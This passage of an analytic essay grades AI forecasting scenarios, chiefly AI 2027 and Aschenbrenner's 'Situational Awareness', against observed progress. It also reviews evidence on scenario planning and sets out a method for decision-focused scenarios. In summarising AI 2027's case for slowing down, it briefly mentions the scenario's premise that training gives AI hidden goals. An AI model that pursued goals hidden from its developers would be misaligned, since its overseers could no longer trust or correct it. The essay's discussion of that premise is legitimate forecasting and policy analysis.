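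*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier outside assessment, was more favorable. It concluded that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, about a month late. That is too generous on SWE-bench, where no model reached 85 percent all year. But the two assessments are closer than they look, because if five months of predicted progress took six, the pace was 83 percent of the prediction, almost the same as the median over individual predictions. "A month late" sounds like a much smaller miss than "65 percent of the pace," partly because progress at a fixed fraction of the predicted pace falls further behind over time.

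### The error in the graph

One important measure of AI progress grew faster or slower than forecast in 2025, depending on which version of the forecast is used. The length of coding task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the team's April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the team's published graph, because that curve contained an error.

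Neither that curve nor the one the team meant to draw came from running the model. One of the forecasters later explained that they had used a simplified formula in which each doubling takes 15 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the curve reaches infinity after 4 ÷ 0.15, or about 27 months. The team had chosen the 15 percent so that the curve would reach a superhuman coder at roughly the right date. So although the graph looked like a trend leading to 2027, it illustrated the story and wasn't separate evidence for it.

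The model had mistakes of its own. In June 2025, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* argued that its structure was questionable and that very little data supported it. The forecasters, who had offered a bounty for criticism, paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reported that, in one version of the model with Lifland's settings, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

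They still argued that the curve bends upwards. An AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend at some point, but not a way to tell when, and titotal had shown that very different curves fit the same past data.

### Later grades

A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the overall pace from 65 to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the averaging. It dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. Those scores had fallen well short of the prediction, so removing them raises the average, but the update also dropped predictions for late 2025 about computing power, which had mostly been on pace. Because the list of predictions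 changed, readers can't tell how much of the rise came from faster progress.

METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent.

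| Date of grade | What the graders compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Predictions for August 2025 | About a month late |
| February 2026 | 15 numbers for 2025, by category | 58–66% of the pace |
| February 2026 | The same 15 numbers, one by one | Mean 75%, median 84% |
| July 2026 | Preliminary update | About 75% |
| August 2026 | A revised list | 70–90% |
| November 2026 | How much AI speeds up AI progress | Five months ahead |

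All the team's forecasters now expect an AI system in 2027 that can replace a company's human researchers, unless people deliberately slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance somewhat below 50 percent, and worries that some people are overreacting. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so "five months ahead" is much less certain than a test score.

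AI's contribution to AI research was the measure that moved furthest and the hardest to observe. In February, it had been well behind the scenario, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. They said this arguably made the grade too harsh. A planner who assumed that progress would continue at 65 percent of the scenario's pace would have expected takeoff to begin in late 2027 at the earliest. But if AI's contribution grows quickly, the pace in an early year is a poor guide to the pace in the next.

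### What the pace leaves ungraded

*AI 2027* could have scored 100 percent on all 15 numbers and still have been wrong about what people should do. A rival scenario could include the same test scores, revenues and chips through 2026, but have ordinary training produce AI whose goals match its developers' goals. It would get the same grade while giving readers much less reason to slow AI development.

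The case for slowing down in *AI 2027* rests on three causal claims: that training gives AI hidden goals, that competition with China makes the company reluctant to stop, and that a few months of extra work can make the difference between survival and extinction. A commenter on the February grades pointed out that nobody can yet measure alignment the way they can measure performance on SWE-bench, so a claim that a model is aligned may stay untested until something goes wrong.

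Some of the claims about people and governments can already be checked. In the chapter "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, China brings its AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring chips. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that this hadn't happened. Yet the best Chinese models were about four months behind, close to the six months in the story. The story was therefore roughly right about the gap, but without the government action that was supposed to help maintain it. Grading the gap alone would give the story's explanation too much credit.

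In the story, OpenBrain also had a lead of three to nine months over other developers. By early 2026 the real lead among the top American companies was between zero and two months. Lifland and Kokotajlo mention this difference among the qualitative predictions, most of which they judged to be on pace, but it matters more to the advice than the SWE-bench miss does. A company six months ahead can pause for three and still be first, but if it is only one month ahead, its competitors would have to pause too. The slowdown ending therefore needs an agreement among American companies that wasn't necessary in the story.

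### Three graders of "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had earlier reviewed Carlsmith's report, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". It predicted AI able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and a government project to build superintelligence. At least three people have graded it, and their impressions differ partly because they graded different things.

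Aschenbrenner expected more computing power and better algorithms each to contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined tenfold annual increase. A year later, Nathan Delisle found that the evidence roughly supported this. Individual models fell up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend, which is equivalent to six months of progress at the predicted rate.

Jamie Harris reviewed the whole essay in March 2026 and found more to criticise. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, AI revenue reached a rate of about $100 billion a year, but Harris's most generous count was $60 billion. AI had also passed the tests without producing the shock that Aschenbrenner described. By Todd's count, the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion by July, though neither company had reached that figure alone.

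In a third assessment, from mid-2026, the grader judged three of eight predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade while secret methods gave American companies a lasting lead. Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. The prediction could be defended on a narrow reading, since the very best models were still secret. The grader chose the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's advice to guard the companies' secrets depends on it. If a rival can download something nearly as good within months, secrecy only delays the rival.

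One commenter thought the open models were still so far behind that the arms race was as urgent as ever. More test scores won't settle this disagreement, because it is about how large a lead has to be before it matters. The grader had at least stated that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict, so a later dispute can be about the size of the gap instead of the meaning of "fade".

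### Whether scenarios improve decisions

In their reply to titotal, the *AI 2027* forecasters compared their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan. Armies use these games even though none will match the real war. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that war games help.

Management researchers have tested scenario planning in experiments. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that it made people less likely to change their choice when the same options were described differently, and improved their decisions. In a 2015 study of long-range investments, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked transport experts to judge projects before and after working with scenarios. The experts came to favour investments that would do well in the scenario they had read. Those who used several scenarios came to prefer more flexible investments.

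This suggests that a single vivid story can be worse than none if it draws people towards a plan that works only in that story. A set of scenarios is safer. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, built several scenarios from 25 factors that might shape AI's future. Kokotajlo and his co-writers gave *AI 2027* two endings, partly so that readers wouldn't think them more certain than they were. But both endings have the same fast takeoff, so the second doesn't help anyone prepare for a slow takeoff.

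The best evidence for role-playing exercises comes from forecasting. Kesten Green gave people descriptions of real but disguised conflicts and asked what the parties would decide. People who only thought about the conflicts were right about 30 percent of the time, little better than chance, and game theory experts did hardly any better. When students acted out the roles, their decisions matched the real ones about 60 percent of the time. Acting out a conflict forces people to respond to what the other side does, which a person thinking alone can easily neglect. Green could check the answers because the conflicts were over and each had a short list of possible outcomes.

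Exercises about AI lack that check. In Intelligence Rising, participants play the leaders of governments and AI companies over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024), draws on 43 games. Races between developers tended to be destabilising, players often made international agreements that proved fragile, and weak cybersecurity or a sudden crisis could change the course of a game. These are the facilitators' own observations, and their rules determine how dangerous a race is. If the rules make racing risky, many games will end badly even if real races are not risky. A better test would randomly choose which officials play first, then give all of them the same unfamiliar decision. Judges who don't know who played would assess the answers.

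Writing a scenario can still expose a gap in a plan. Lifland's team tried for some time to write an ending in which people slow AI development for much longer than a few months, in case alignment takes that long. They couldn't find one in which the governments' behaviour seemed realistic. From this they learned where the plan was weakest, though it doesn't prove that such a slowdown is impossible. The verified agreement between the United States and China in *AI 2040* is an attempt to fix that weakness.

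Readers may take a different lesson from a scenario than the one intended. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that people have broadly taken it as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI. If so, the story may have encouraged the race that its worse ending warns against. Reaching the vice president is a success in communication, but it isn't yet evidence that the scenario improved any decisions.

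### Designing a scenario that someone can use

A scenario writer can avoid many of these problems by starting from the decision the scenario should inform. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project called for people to test AI policy proposals against concrete scenarios. For example, a government might be willing to delay AI for a year only if the chance of a rival taking the lead was below one in three, but currently put that chance at one in two.

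The writer writes two branches, one in which the rival is preparing to overtake and one in which it isn't, and looks for an event that is much more likely in one than in the other. Suppose the branches start out equally likely, and the rival has a 70 percent chance of merging its AI companies into a national project by the end of next year if it is preparing to overtake, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If the merger happens, the chance that the rival is preparing to overtake rises to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.10), or 78 percent. If the merger doesn't happen, that chance falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.40), or 27 percent, and the government should delay.

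The writer should publish the date, the definition of a merger and both probabilities beforehand. Otherwise the writer will be tempted to count a loose partnership as a merger, or to drop the indicator once it looks bad. Someone outside the team, preferably with no stake in the delay, should then decide whether the merger happened. This need not be expensive, considering what the *AI 2027* team learned for $1,000. The government should also say in advance that it will delay if there is no merger, because an official who already opposes the delay can always find another reason to put it off.
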